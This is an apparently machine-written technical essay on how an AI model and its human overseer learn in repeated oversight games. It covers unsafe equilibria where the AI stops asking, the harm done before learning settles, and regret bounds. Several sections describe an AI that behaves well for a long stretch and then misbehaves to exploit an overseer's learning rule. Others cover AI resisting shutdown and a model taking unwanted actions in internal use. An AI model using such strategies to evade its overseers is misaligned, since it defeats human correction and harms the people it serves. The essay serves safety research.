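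A rising reward curve is not evidence that training is on the safe side of the border. If the AI starts at 0.1% and the human at 3%, learning leads to play/trust under either rule. Their shared payoff still climbs steadily from −10.0028 to −10, because both save the small costs of asking and overseeing. Theorem 4 of Overman and Bayati extends their Theorem 1 to a series of switches from asking to playing. It also keeps the human's policy fixed, so it allows the AI to give up asking step by step while the human trusts.

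### What moves the outcome

Which equilibrium learning reaches depends on the players' relative speeds as well as their starting points. Suppose that, under replicator dynamics, the AI initially asks once in 1,000 times. If the AI adapts ten times as fast as the human, the human needs an initial oversight rate of only 1.6% to reach the safe outcome, because the AI responds while there is still some oversight left. If the human adapts ten times as fast as the AI, the required rate rises to about 16.5%. Quick adjustment by overseers can therefore make the unsafe outcome more likely when the AI rarely asks at first.

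The border depends on the ratio of the costs to the loss that oversight prevents. In the example, each cost is 0.1 and the loss is 10, so the ratio is 1%. For small ratios, the share of random starts that lead to the unsafe outcome is about 3.3 times the square of the ratio. If asking and overseeing each cost 1, that share rises from 0.03% to about 3%, and an AI that starts by asking once in 1,000 times needs a human who starts by overseeing about 50% of the time to avoid the unsafe outcome.

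Besides moving the border, forced exploration can eliminate the pull of play/trust entirely. Suppose that during training each player acts at random 10% of the time, choosing either action with equal probability. Even a human who has otherwise settled on trusting then oversees 5% of the time. Against that human, the AI gains 10 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.4 by asking, so play/trust no longer attracts learners. In this game, any exploration rate above 2% has the same effect, even if only one player explores. When training ends and exploration stops, ask/oversee remains a strict equilibrium, so neither player has a reason to leave it.

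In larger populations, occasional mistakes can play a similar role. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied this in 1993. In their models, players mostly choose a best response to what others have been doing but sometimes choose at random. Play can then leave any equilibrium eventually, and the question is where it spends most of its time. As mistakes become rarer, play concentrates on the equilibria that take the most simultaneous mistakes to leave. Game theorists call these *stochastically stable*. (Giannou and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, namely that play starting near an equilibrium stays near it with high probability.)

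Suppose 1,000 AI systems and 1,000 overseers meet at random in the ask/oversee game. If everyone is at play/trust and 11 overseers oversee by mistake in the same round, the oversight rate rises above 1% and asking becomes the better choice for every AI. Leaving ask/oversee would take 991 simultaneous mistakes on one side, so ask/oversee is the stochastically stable equilibrium.

But the long run may be too long to matter. If each participant makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, 11 simultaneous mistakes in either population happen only about once in 50 million rounds, though they happen in most rounds if the rate is once in 100. The argument also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when the AI systems are all copies of one model. And in some coordination games, the equilibrium that best resists mistakes is worse for everyone than another equilibrium.

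### Mapping starting points to outcomes

A developer can draw the border exactly for a game with two probabilities, but larger games need other methods, such as one that Rashida Hakim, Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2024. They draw an arrow from one combination of actions to another whenever a single player gains by making that switch. A *sink equilibrium* is a group of combinations where following the arrows can lead from any one to any other but never out of the group. The method uses replicator dynamics with a little noise to estimate how likely learning is to end in each sink, given a probability distribution over starting points.

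Ask/oversee has two sinks, each a single cell. Arrows lead to both from the cell where the AI asks and the human trusts, because the AI gains 0.1 by switching to play and the human gains 9.9 by switching to oversight. The inspection example has one sink, which contains all four cells. Hakim and colleagues found a fast algorithm for starting points without randomisation. For other starting points, they drew samples and simulated the learning.

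The usefulness of the estimate depends on the starting distribution. Uniform sampling would give a 99.97% probability for ask/oversee, which is correct but of little use if the AI starts by asking once in a million times. For a trained system, a better test would start many runs from policies the developer expects, and then from deliberately worse ones, such as a model trained or prompted to avoid interruptions. The runs should also vary the overseer's starting habits, since the border depends on both players.

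### The tool-use experiment

Overman and Bayati provide the most direct evidence on whether language models reach the safe equilibrium of an oversight game. (Their lava grid also ended with no violations.) They took 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email, smart locks and payment services to follow underspecified instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, converted each scenario into a game with about ten states, about two of them risky. The researchers trained on 114 games and kept 30 for testing.

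In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to let party guests into the house from 8 pm. The assistant might misread who had an invitation, and it might give the guests permanent access because the user named no end time. Proceeding without oversight at the first of these two risky points has an 80% chance of a penalty of 40. Asking and overseeing each reduce the payoff by 3, at safe points as well as risky ones. Overman and Bayati calculate that asking and overseeing only at the two risky points gives an average payoff of about +21, compared with about −18 for doing so everywhere and −32 for never doing so.

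The same frozen 30-billion-parameter language model played both the AI and the human, with a separate small set of trained weights for each. Each player acted at random 10% of the time during training, but not in tests.

Averaged over ten runs, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model in the human role oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%. Both players' rates at risky states were at least 97.9% in every run, but the AI's rate of asking at safe states ranged from 0% to 19.3%. The average test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. So the models learned to distinguish risky states from safe ones in games they had not trained on, even though the state descriptions did not label risk.

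This is good evidence that separate learners can reach the safe equilibrium from the starting point that Overman and Bayati used. But at the start of training, the AI already chose to ask, and the overseer to oversee, at about 85% of risky states. Their prompts told the AI to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky and gave the overseer similar advice. Training therefore had little room to improve coordination at risky states. Behavior changed more at safe states, where both rates fell from between 40% and 50% to below 10%.

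Exploration alone was probably too weak to remove the unsafe equilibrium, but it did make that equilibrium's basin smaller. Both conclusions are inferred from the published settings, since Overman and Bayati report no runs without exploration. At the guest-list decision, proceeding without oversight loses 0.8 × 40 = 32 on average, so asking is better for the AI only if the human oversees more than 3/32, or 9.4%, of the time. Exploration guarantees oversight only 5% of the time, so an AI facing a human who otherwise always trusts would still lose 1.4 on average by asking. Even at the highest risk and penalty they describe, 95% and 50, the threshold is 6.3%. The basin is smaller because exploration lowers the rate at which the human must deliberately oversee at the guest-list decision from 9.4% to about 5%.

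The starting policy is a more likely explanation. In a one-step version of the guest-list decision, with policy gradient and no exploration, learning that starts with the AI asking 85% of the time ends at the safe equilibrium unless the human starts by overseeing less than about 0.9% of the time. The model in the human role started at almost a hundred times that rate. One step is a reasonable approximation because the training method credited each choice only with the reward from its own step.

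The result would be more informative about deployment if the runs had started from less favourable policies. Both players began as the same model with similar instructions, so they were likely to agree on which steps looked risky. A tired human overseer might start with a very different policy, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. There were also only ten runs. Even if they were a random sample of runs from this starting point, ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level. Overman and Bayati call them "successful training runs", so it is unclear whether other runs failed.

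### Losing deference through certainty

A basin describes learning in a game whose payoffs stay the same. If the AI is also learning what the human wants, the payoffs it expects change too, and the safe equilibrium can disappear. Dable-Heath and colleagues ask whether agents could "learn their way" out of deference like this. They suggest modelling agents that start with a probability distribution over possible games and update it by Bayes' rule as they observe the human. They hypothesize that the agents would come to share the human's true preferences and then stop deferring if the human is not perfectly rational, but they did not test this.

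The earlier 70/30 off-switch example shows how quickly this could happen. If the human is right 95% of the time, the robot waits for approval, because it is only 70% confident that its action is good. If the human then approves, the robot's confidence rises to about 98% by Bayes' rule. That is higher than the human's reliability, so the robot doesn't wait the next time the same action comes up.

The loss of deference does no harm in this case because the robot has a 2% chance of being wrong and the human has a 5% chance. Asking again would make the outcome worse on average. The loss is dangerous when the robot's model of the human omits a reason people approve bad actions, such as haste. The robot can then become certain of something false and stop asking the only person who could correct it.

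Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest regularisation, which would limit how far the agents can move from their initial configuration. They expect the right amount to depend on the application, and acknowledge that restricting learning has a drawback. For example, a coffee machine that can't adapt may make coffee that is acceptable to everybody, but never the coffee that is best for its owner.

### The claim that corrigibility has a broad basin

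Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took a more optimistic view of learning in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so an AI that is corrigible enough will tend to become more so. He reasoned that overseers want to be able to find and fix an AI's mistakes, so an AI that is roughly disposed to do what its overseer wants will help by reporting its own flaws and building successors that are also open to correction. Developers would not need to get the AI exactly right at first, because its remaining errors would shrink over time.

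Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, thinks the pressure is away from deference. An AI that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal while off. On this view, deference is an exception that capable reasoning tends to remove, and a small error in an AI's deference would grow.

Christiano can answer that the AI he describes has no separate goal for deference to interfere with. It tries to do what the overseer currently wants, which includes accepting correction. The disagreement is then about whether training would produce this motivation or only behaviour that resembles it while the overseer is watching. Wei Dai, another critic, has questioned whether an AI can safely learn corrigibility from human examples, since it would have to apply the idea in situations very unlike them. Supporters can reply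 that the AI does not need a perfect grasp of the idea if developers keep correcting it while they still can. That reply works for errors that leave the AI willing to report problems, but not for an error in that willingness, which the AI would have less reason to report.

Neither side has yet identified a basin in the mathematical sense. That would require a set of possible AI dispositions, a rule for how training and self-correction change them, and a boundary between those that improve and those that get worse. Calling the basin "broad" also requires a way to measure its size. In ask/oversee, 99.7% of random starts lead to deference under policy gradient, but an AI that starts by asking once in 10,000 times reaches deference only if its overseer starts by checking almost everything. Christiano's argument also depends on the overseer, because an AI's reports of its own flaws lead to corrections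 only if somebody acts on them.

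## Counting the harm done before learning settles

An AI and an overseer can cause a lot of harm before reaching the safe equilibrium. The period before learning settles is called the *transient*, and an equilibrium claim does not limit how long it lasts or what happens during it.

To estimate the expected harm, divide the transient into steps, multiply three numbers at each step, and add up the results:

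H = Σₜ vₜ Nₜ sₜ, for t from 1 to T.

Here vₜ is the share of actions at step t that are unsafe. The exposure Nₜ is the number of actions with real consequences taken at that step. The severity sₜ is the average harm an unsafe action does, and T is the step at which learning settles.

Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions a day, and the share that are unsafe falls in a straight line from 1% to zero over 100 days. The average share is 0.5%, so the AI takes 500 unsafe actions in total. If each costs $200 to put right, the harm done before learning settles costs $100,000. If learning takes 1,000 days instead, the cost is $1 million, although the equilibrium is the same.

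Reducing exposure early on, when the AI is least safe, lowers total harm only if the AI can learn without that exposure. If learning depends on the number of actions taken, cutting them from 1,000 a day to 100 makes the period before learning settles ten times as long and leaves total harm unchanged.

### Harm that can happen only once

Adding up makes sense for harms that people can repair or compensate. For irreversible harm, such as the destruction of the only copy of a medical archive, the relevant figure is the chance that it happens at least once. If dₜ is the probability that a single action causes it, and the actions fail independently, that chance is

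P = 1 − Πₜ (1 − dₜ)^Nₜ ≈ 1 − exp(−Σₜ dₜ Nₜ).

If each of the 500 unsafe actions above has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being irreversible, the expected number of irreversible actions is 0.5 and P is about 39%. Halving the length of the transient lowers P to 22%.

Copies of one model may fail together, which breaks the independence assumption. The expected number of failures stays the same, but they come in clusters, so the chance of at least one failure is lower than the formula gives and the damage is greater when failures occur.

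If learning cycles forever, as in the inspection example, the total harm has no limit, and one can only state the average harm per round. In that example, unchecked resistance causes an average loss of 9 × 4/45 = 0.8 per round.

### The Lavaland experiment

Overman and Bayati published a violation rate over the course of training in Lavaland, their lava grid, so we can try to add up the harm done there. The grid has 10 × 12 squares. An AI starts in one corner and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite one. It loses 0.1 for each step on dirt and 0.2 for each step on grass. Overman and Bayati first trained a policy for 5,000 episodes on a map without lava, and it learned to follow the dirt corridors. They then froze the policy and put lava in three places along those corridors. Without intervention, the policy walks through all three.

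Two learners, one acting as the AI and the other as the human, then played the Oversight Game with the frozen policy's proposals. When the AI asked and the human oversaw, a random action that avoided immediate danger replaced the proposal, so the simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal.

Overman and Bayati trained both learners by policy gradient for 5,000 iterations, with batches of 32 episodes. At each checkpoint they ran 50 test episodes in which each learner always took the action its policy ranked highest. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 iterations, and both learners' intervention rates fell from about 50% to 28.2%. A second version, which gave the learners separate penalties and made the human's penalty for overseeing ten times the AI's penalty for asking, also ended without violations.

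The first 2,500 iterations contain 2,500 × 32 = 80,000 episodes. If the violation rate is the share of episodes with a violation, and it fell in a straight line, it averaged 7.5%, or about 6,000 episodes. This estimate is on the high side because the published curve falls faster at first.

The number of violations in training could still be higher, because the test episodes leave out the random choices learners make while they train. Two learners who each choose at random between their two actions let an unsafe proposal through three times out of four. Overman and Bayati also don't specify whether the 15% is a share of episodes or of steps, and if it is a share of steps, there would be many more violations.

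Exploration weakens the pull of an unsafe equilibrium, but their tool-use experiment shows how many violations it can add. With 10% random choices in training, each player took the wrong one of two actions at least 5% of the time. Even with perfect policies, oversight would fail at 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of risky decisions. At the guest-list decision, which has an 80% risk, 7.8% of visits would end in a violation. A full run had 3,200 episodes, so if all of them had used that scenario, this one decision would have produced about 250 violations.

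These violations harm no one in a simulation, but no bank could deploy a payment assistant that made 6,000 unauthorised transfers before it learned to ask for permission.

### Slow learning near an unstable equilibrium

The learners in Lavaland settled fairly quickly, but learning is much slower near an unstable equilibrium, where the players have almost no reason to prefer either action. In the ask/oversee example, if both players start slightly above the 1% equilibrium, they reach the safe equilibrium only after a long plateau.

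The table gives the expected number of unsafe actions that go through before both players choose the safe action 99% of the time. In these calculations, both players start at the same rate and learn from exact payoffs with a step size of 0.01.

| Both players start at | Exponential weights | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 13 |
| 2% | 150 | 2,100 |
| 1.1% | 490 | 15,400 |

All six cases end at the same safe equilibrium, so a convergence theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

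Policy gradient also lets unsafe actions accumulate without limit. Once both players almost always choose the safe action, the remaining chance of an unsafe action shrinks only in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. In this example, every tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 4.7 unsafe actions. If a fixed share of them is irreversible, irreversible harm will eventually happen with probability 1, even though the unsafe rate falls to zero. Under exponential weights, the chance shrinks exponentially and the total stays finite. A developer who uses policy gradient can prevent this accumulation by ending training and having both players always take the more probable action, though a real human may still act unsafely.

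### Slow learning in large potential games

Potential games are the most favourable case for convergence, but in large ones convergence can take an extremely long time. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, study *fictitious play*, in which each player chooses a best response to the average of the other's past actions. They construct games where both players always receive the same payoff. In one of these games, each player has six actions. Eleven of the 36 cells in the payoff table hold the payoffs 1 to 11, arranged in a spiral, and the rest hold 0. From each cell on the spiral except the last, one player can gain 1 by changing action to reach the next cell. The cell worth 11 is the only equilibrium.

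Players who took turns choosing a best response to each other's latest action would get from the cell worth 1 to the cell worth 11 in ten switches. Under fictitious play, they first reach the cell worth 11 after about 4.7 million rounds, according to a hand calculation that assumes they keep their current actions in a tie. It takes longer because each player responds to the average of the other's past actions. When they reach the cell worth 5, the action that one player should abandon has accumulated a total payoff of 140. The better action gains on it by only 1 per round, so the switch takes 141 rounds. By the last switch, the total to overcome is more than 4.2 million.

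Panageas and colleagues prove that, with n actions per player, the time grows at least in proportion to 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, however the players break ties. Starting from a random pair of actions reduces this bound on the expected time only by a factor of n². If only the best cell were safe, the players would act unsafely throughout that time, even though they share the same goal.

*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) extends the result from fictitious play, an extreme rule, to the family that includes exponential weights. In some two-player potential games, the number of rounds these rules need grows exponentially with the number of actions, even if the step size shrinks over time. With many players who have two actions each, fictitious play can take doubly exponential time. *Convergence of Regret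 Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) gives a similar two-player bound for regret matching, a rule that favours the actions a player most regrets not having taken.

A developer may not notice that play is taking a long time to approach equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the potential never falls if the step size is constant and small enough, so the players' shared payoff can keep rising slowly in the meantime. With suitable step sizes, the players' average regret also shrinks at the usual rate. A bound on regret can therefore hold long before play is near an equilibrium.

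These are worst cases that depend on carefully built payoff tables with many actions, and they don't affect either of the two-action examples. Faster rules also exist, such as the gradient method that Leonardos and colleagues analysed.

Slow learning does not even require a second learner. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a task for a single system with at most three actions in each state. The system starts by choosing uniformly at random and knows its gradients exactly. With |S| states, step size η and discount factor γ, it can still need at least

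(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

iterations to get within 0.07 of the best average value, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

The important states form a chain. Learning the right action in one of them takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 iterations, the state two places later takes about 32,000, the state two places after that 5.6 million, and the state another two places on 13 billion. An AI could therefore take impractically long to learn when to ask its overseer, even if the overseer's behavior never changes, when the benefit of asking appears only many steps later.

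Li and colleagues contrast this with *natural policy gradient*, a variant that underlies several widely used training methods. Its known bound is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)²ε) and does not depend on the number of states. They take their result as a hint that ordinary policy gradient needs a modified update or a suitable penalty term.

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) notes that learning dynamics can be arbitrarily complex outside potential games. A month without incidents is therefore weak evidence that learning has settled.

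### What starts the transient again

The harm sum covers one transient, but a deployed system may go through many. Replacing the model, assigning it a new task or changing its overseer can each put the players far from equilibrium again.

Suppose the AI in the ask/oversee example has learned to always ask, and a new overseer starts by overseeing one time in 1,000. If the overseer learns at the rate of exponential weights with a step size of 0.01, about 14 unsafe actions go through before they oversee reliably. If they learn as slowly as policy gradient, about 1,000 go through. In either case, ten such changes of overseer let through ten times as many.

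Replacing the AI can be worse. Suppose a human has settled at overseeing 98% of steps, and the developer brings in a new model that asks once in 10,000 times. If both learn by policy gradient, the new pair starts in the unsafe basin, because the human would have to start above 98.9% to avoid it. The developer therefore can't infer where the new pair will end up from the fact that the old pair converged.

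New tasks also change payoffs. In Lavaland, the frozen policy was safe until the map included lava. But learners may carry useful habits over to new tasks, as the language models in the tool-use experiment did. Each kind of change therefore needs its own measurement of how much of the transient it brings back.

### Harm before deployment

Developers reported in 2026 that harm can occur before deployment, though people sometimes treat the transient as a matter for training and harm as a matter for deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more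 visibility and control before restoring limited access.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, so testing needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. It also notes that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions. In the harm sum, this increases exposure. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing irreversible harm, a task of 50 steps carries a risk of 0.05%, and a task of 5,000 steps a risk of nearly 5%.

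These incidents show that Nₜ can be above zero before release, so a safety case that begins on the release date would leave out such harm. They do not test any equilibrium theorem, because OpenAI does not specify a game or payoffs in its account, or claim that the model and its users were at an equilibrium or approaching one through learning.

### Confining the transient to simulation

If several conditions hold, developers can avoid this harm by confining the learning that would cause it to a simulation, where exposure is zero. This approach works for Lavaland and for much of ordinary training.

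The simulation has to be closed, so that nothing the AI does inside it affects real accounts, machines or people. It also has to contain the hazards that matter and measure their harm correctly. The frozen policy in Lavaland was trained on 5,000 simulated episodes and was unsafe because none of them contained lava. Learning must have settled before release, and the developer needs evidence that it has. Even if 50 independent test episodes contain no violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. After release, the AI must stop exploring and learning, or the harm sum must include any further learning.

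Overman and Bayati discuss the need for a safe "sandbox" in which the AI and the human can adapt to each other. They think this need is not a significant barrier when the human is an expert who can give reliable corrections, but is a serious problem when the AI is better at the task than the human. In that case, the human may be able to prevent a disaster only by stopping all progress, which could teach the AI not to ask.

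Even an expert who spent only one minute on each of the 80,000 episodes that the learners in Lavaland needed would need about 1,300 hours, or 33 working weeks. Developers will therefore usually train against a simulated overseer, as Overman and Bayati did in both of their experiments. At deployment, a person replaces the simulated overseer, and a new transient begins with real consequences. Its length depends on how closely the simulation matched the way that person oversees and learns.

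## Replacing the equilibrium claim with a regret bound

A developer who cannot show that learning settles can instead claim that the learner's total loss over a stated number of rounds will exceed some benchmark by at most a stated amount. This regret bound requires neither an equilibrium nor convergence, and it also covers any period before learning settles.

### The standard bound and its proof

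The best-known bound of this kind is for exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge. Suppose a learner has N actions with losses between 0 and 1, and sees every action's loss after each round. The learner starts by giving each action a weight of 1. After each round, it multiplies the weight of action i by exp(−ηℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the action's loss in that round and η is the step size.

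The proof tracks the total weight W. Each round changes W by the factor Σ pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of action i, and a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that this factor is at most exp(−η Σ pᵢℓᵢ + η²/8). If L is the learner's expected total loss over T rounds, then at the end W is at most N exp(−ηL + η²T/8). But W is also at least as large as the weight of the best single action, which is exp(−ηL*) if that action's total loss is L*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

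L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

L − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With two actions, the regret bound is about 59 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.6% per round, and about 589 over a million rounds, or 0.06% per round. The bound holds wherever the losses come from, even if the other player is learning, cycling or trying to do harm.

The bound gets worse if the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. The EXP3 algorithm handles this case by dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that action, which makes the loss estimates correct on average. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses a bound of √(7TN ln N) for EXP3. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 312, or 3.1% per round. The bound also grows much faster with the number of actions. With 1,000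 actions, the bound is 186 for a learner who sees every action's outcome but about 22,000 for EXP3, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 10,000.

### Whose regret, and against what

These figures are for losses between 0 and 1, so we have to multiply them by the real range. In the ask/oversee example, payoffs run from −10.1 to −0.2, a range of 9.9, and the bound of 59 becomes about 583. If one mistake can cost a billion dollars, the same bound allows losses of 59 billion. The bound also allows the losses to come close together. A learner that has done well for 9,900 rounds may still lose the maximum in 59 of the last 100. Once learning stops, the bound no longer applies.

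A bound on the human's regret is much more useful than a bound on the AI's. In the inspection example, an AI that always resists a human who never checks has no regret, while the human loses 9 in every round. The human loses 1 whenever they check, whatever the AI does, so if they use exponential weights for 10,000 rounds, their average loss is at most 1 + 9 × 0.0059, or about 1.05. They lose 9 each time resistance goes uncaught, so this can happen in at most 11.7% of rounds on average, whether or not play cycles. For this limit to hold, the human must find out afterwards whether the AI resisted in the rounds they did not check. If they see only the outcome of their own choice, EXP3's bound raises the limit to 14.2%. If they never notice the harm, neither bound applies.

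In the ask/oversee example, low regret gives no such protection. Suppose the AI always plays and the human always trusts. Because play/trust is an equilibrium, neither would have gained by switching alone, so both have zero regret and zero swap regret. Yet over 10,000 rounds, each loses 100,000, compared with 2,000 at ask/oversee, and about 2,000 unsafe actions go through.

The two examples differ because regret holds the other player's behaviour fixed. That makes no difference to a human who compares their results with those of always checking, since a check lowers their payoff by 1 however the AI reacts. But the value of asking depends on whether the human oversees. A bound on external regret is therefore a safety guarantee only when some fixed action gives an acceptable result whatever the other player does.

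### Counting the other player's reaction

Arora and colleagues proposed *policy regret* to deal with this problem. They point out that ordinary regret compares the learner with an impossible situation, in which the other player reacts to what the learner really did while the learner secretly does something else. A learner can even achieve low regret by provoking the other player until every alternative looks equally bad. Policy regret is instead

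E[Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)] − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y),

where fₜ is the loss in round t, which may depend on all the learner's actions so far. The second term is the total loss if the learner had used action y from the start and the other player had reacted to that.

Suppose that in ask/oversee, the human oversees exactly when the AI asked in the previous round. If the AI always plays, the human always trusts it, and its external regret is zero. If it had always asked, the human would have overseen from the second round on, so its policy regret is about 9.8 per round.

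Arora and colleagues show how to limit policy regret when the other player remembers only the last m rounds. The learner keeps each action for a batch of τ rounds, longer than m, and gives an ordinary algorithm such as EXP3 only the average loss of the batch. By the end of a batch, the other player is reacting to the action under trial. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

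τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With EXP3 and the best choice of τ, the regret bound grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2). For the overseer who remembers one round, batches of 16 give a bound of about 1,890 over 10,000 rounds, which is 1.9 per round when converted to the game's own payoffs. The AI then loses at most about 2.1 per round, compared with 10 at play/trust.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every player with an unlimited memory. The proof uses a player who reacts only to the first move, like an overseer who forms an opinion of the AI in the first round and never changes it. If the AI makes the wrong first move, it loses in every later round, whatever it does. An overseer who learns by exponential weights also draws on the whole history, so the batching result doesn't cover them either.

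*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret guarantees low external regret. In the inspection example, it doesn't. Suppose the human checks exactly when the AI resisted in the previous round. An AI that always defers earns 0, while one that always resisted would earn about −4 per round, so the deferring AI has no policy regret. But the human never checks it, so its external regret is 1 per round. Training this AI for low external regret would push it away from deference.

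Policy regret, as defined here, also compares the AI's earnings only with what a fixed action would earn. Against the same human, an AI that resists in every second round is never caught and earns 0.5 per round, more than either fixed action earns. It has no regret of either kind, but the human loses 5 per round on average.

### When one player exploits the other's learning

A player who knows that the other is a no-regret learner can plan around it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that such a player can get arbitrarily close to the *Stackelberg value* per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant in a certain sense. The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and letting the other respond.

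This helps when the AI is the learner and the human plans. If the human in ask/oversee always oversees, the AI's payoff is 9.9 lower when it plays than when it asks. With total regret of at most 583, the AI can play in at most 59 of 10,000 rounds on average, which lets about 12 unsafe proposals through. This bound assumes that the AI starts out equally likely to play or ask. If it starts by asking only once in 10,000 times, the same proof, with a suitable step size, gives a limit of 215 rounds. There is no unsafe basin here, because the human never stops overseeing. The guarantee does require the AI's training method to be no-regret, which policy gradient is not necessarily. A malicious user who plans can also exploit the AI's learning just as well.

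Suppose the human in the inspection example is the learner and chooses whichever action has the better record. If the AI defers for 8,889 rounds, not checking gains a lead of 8,889 over checking. When the AI begins to resist, each unchecked round reduces that lead by 8, so the AI can resist about 1,111 times before the human starts checking. The human loses about 10,000 in total. They would have lost the same by always checking or by never checking, so they have no regret.

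The AI earns its Stackelberg value of 1/9 per round this way, compared with 0 in the mixed equilibrium. It could earn the same by openly resisting just under 1/9 of the time. Deng and colleagues prove that no planner can average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner that has only two actions. But the theorem limits only the average, so bursts are still possible, which matters if the harm is irreversible. An overseer who considers only the last 100 rounds would cut the bursts to about 11 rounds without changing the average much.

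With three actions, the learner can do worse. The next table gives Deng and colleagues' example, with the AI's payoff first. The labels are invented to suggest oversight, and the payoffs are not meant to be realistic.

| | Human waves it through | Human audits | Human spot-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI behaves** | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **AI misbehaves** | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

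The AI's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to misbehaving more than half of the time, the human audits, and if it misbehaves less often than that, it gains nothing from spot-checks. But suppose it behaves for the first 5,000 rounds and misbehaves for the next 5,000. In the first half, the human learns to wave everything through, and the total payoff from auditing falls to −5,000. Once the AI misbehaves, the total for waving things through soon drops below 0, which is the total for spot-checks, so the human switches to spot-checks. The total for auditing rises by 1 per round but doesn't reach 0 until the very end. The AI therefore earns 2 per round for almost the whole second half, or about 1 per round overall.

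The human has almost no external regret but has swap regret of about 0.5 per round, because auditing would have been better in nearly every round in which they spot-checked. Deng and colleagues prove that no planner can get more than the Stackelberg value against a learner with vanishing swap regret. The exploitable learners are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than another's. Exponential weights and EXP3 are both mean-based. A developer can protect a learning AI or an automated monitor by using a known method to convert a no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. Whether human overseers have low swap regret is an empirical question.

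*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that computing the best plan against a mean-based learner is hard. This is little protection, because a plan can do damage without being the best one. For example, an agent can behave well for a while and then misbehave without solving any hard computational problem.

### The low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* uses a regret bound more optimistically. He considers situations where a few decisions can't matter much, so people care only about an AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the AI starts to misbehave when conditions change, the developer trains it on the new cases, and it improves before the total losses become large. The developer then needs only a good training objective and does not have to foresee every difficult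 case.

More formally, let U[t](y) be the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one output can make to U, and let k be the number of steps between a decision and the first model trained on it. Christiano's goal is for the AI's total utility over T steps to be within

O(ρk√T)

of an aligned model's. The argument works by adding up single steps. Being aligned from step t + 1 onwards is exactly what U[t] assumes will happen after step t, so U[t+1] of the aligned output equals U[t] of the output that the AI really gave. All the intermediate terms cancel, and the total shortfall is the sum over steps of the difference between an aligned output and the actual one. If the training loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the comparison model is fixed, ordinary gradient descent keeps that sum within the bound.

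This scoring also avoids the zero-regret problem at play/trust. Suppose again that the human oversees exactly when the AI asked in the previous round. Playing gains 0.1 immediately but delays the human's oversight by one round. U includes the effect of that delay, so each decision to play loses 9.8 in total.

Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute U in practice, since some consequences take years to appear, and that the training loss of a neural network is not convex. He expects a similar bound to hold anyway, because whatever prevents training from finding the best aligned model should also make it hard to find the best unaligned one. He is clear that this argument is heuristic. He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster if each is too small or too obscure for people to understand. In that case retraining doesn't help, because the objective itself is wrong.

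The bound depends heavily on k. T decisions can lose at most ρT, so, ignoring the constant, the bound improves on that limit only when T exceeds k². If 1,000 decisions pass before retraining takes effect, T must exceed one million.

Irreversible harm defeats the argument in two ways. If a single decision can cause enormous damage, ρ is enormous, and the bound is true but useless. If the AI can corrupt its own training or take control of resources before the next update, that update may never happen. Christiano therefore excludes such cases by assumption and treats them as a separate problem.

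### Asking for help before irreversible actions

Without further assumptions, no learner can solve that problem. Kosoy (2019) gives a two-state example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. Action a earns 1 in every round, while action b leads to what she calls a *trap*, a state where every reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. A learner can't safely find out which environment it is in, so every algorithm has high regret in at least one of them.

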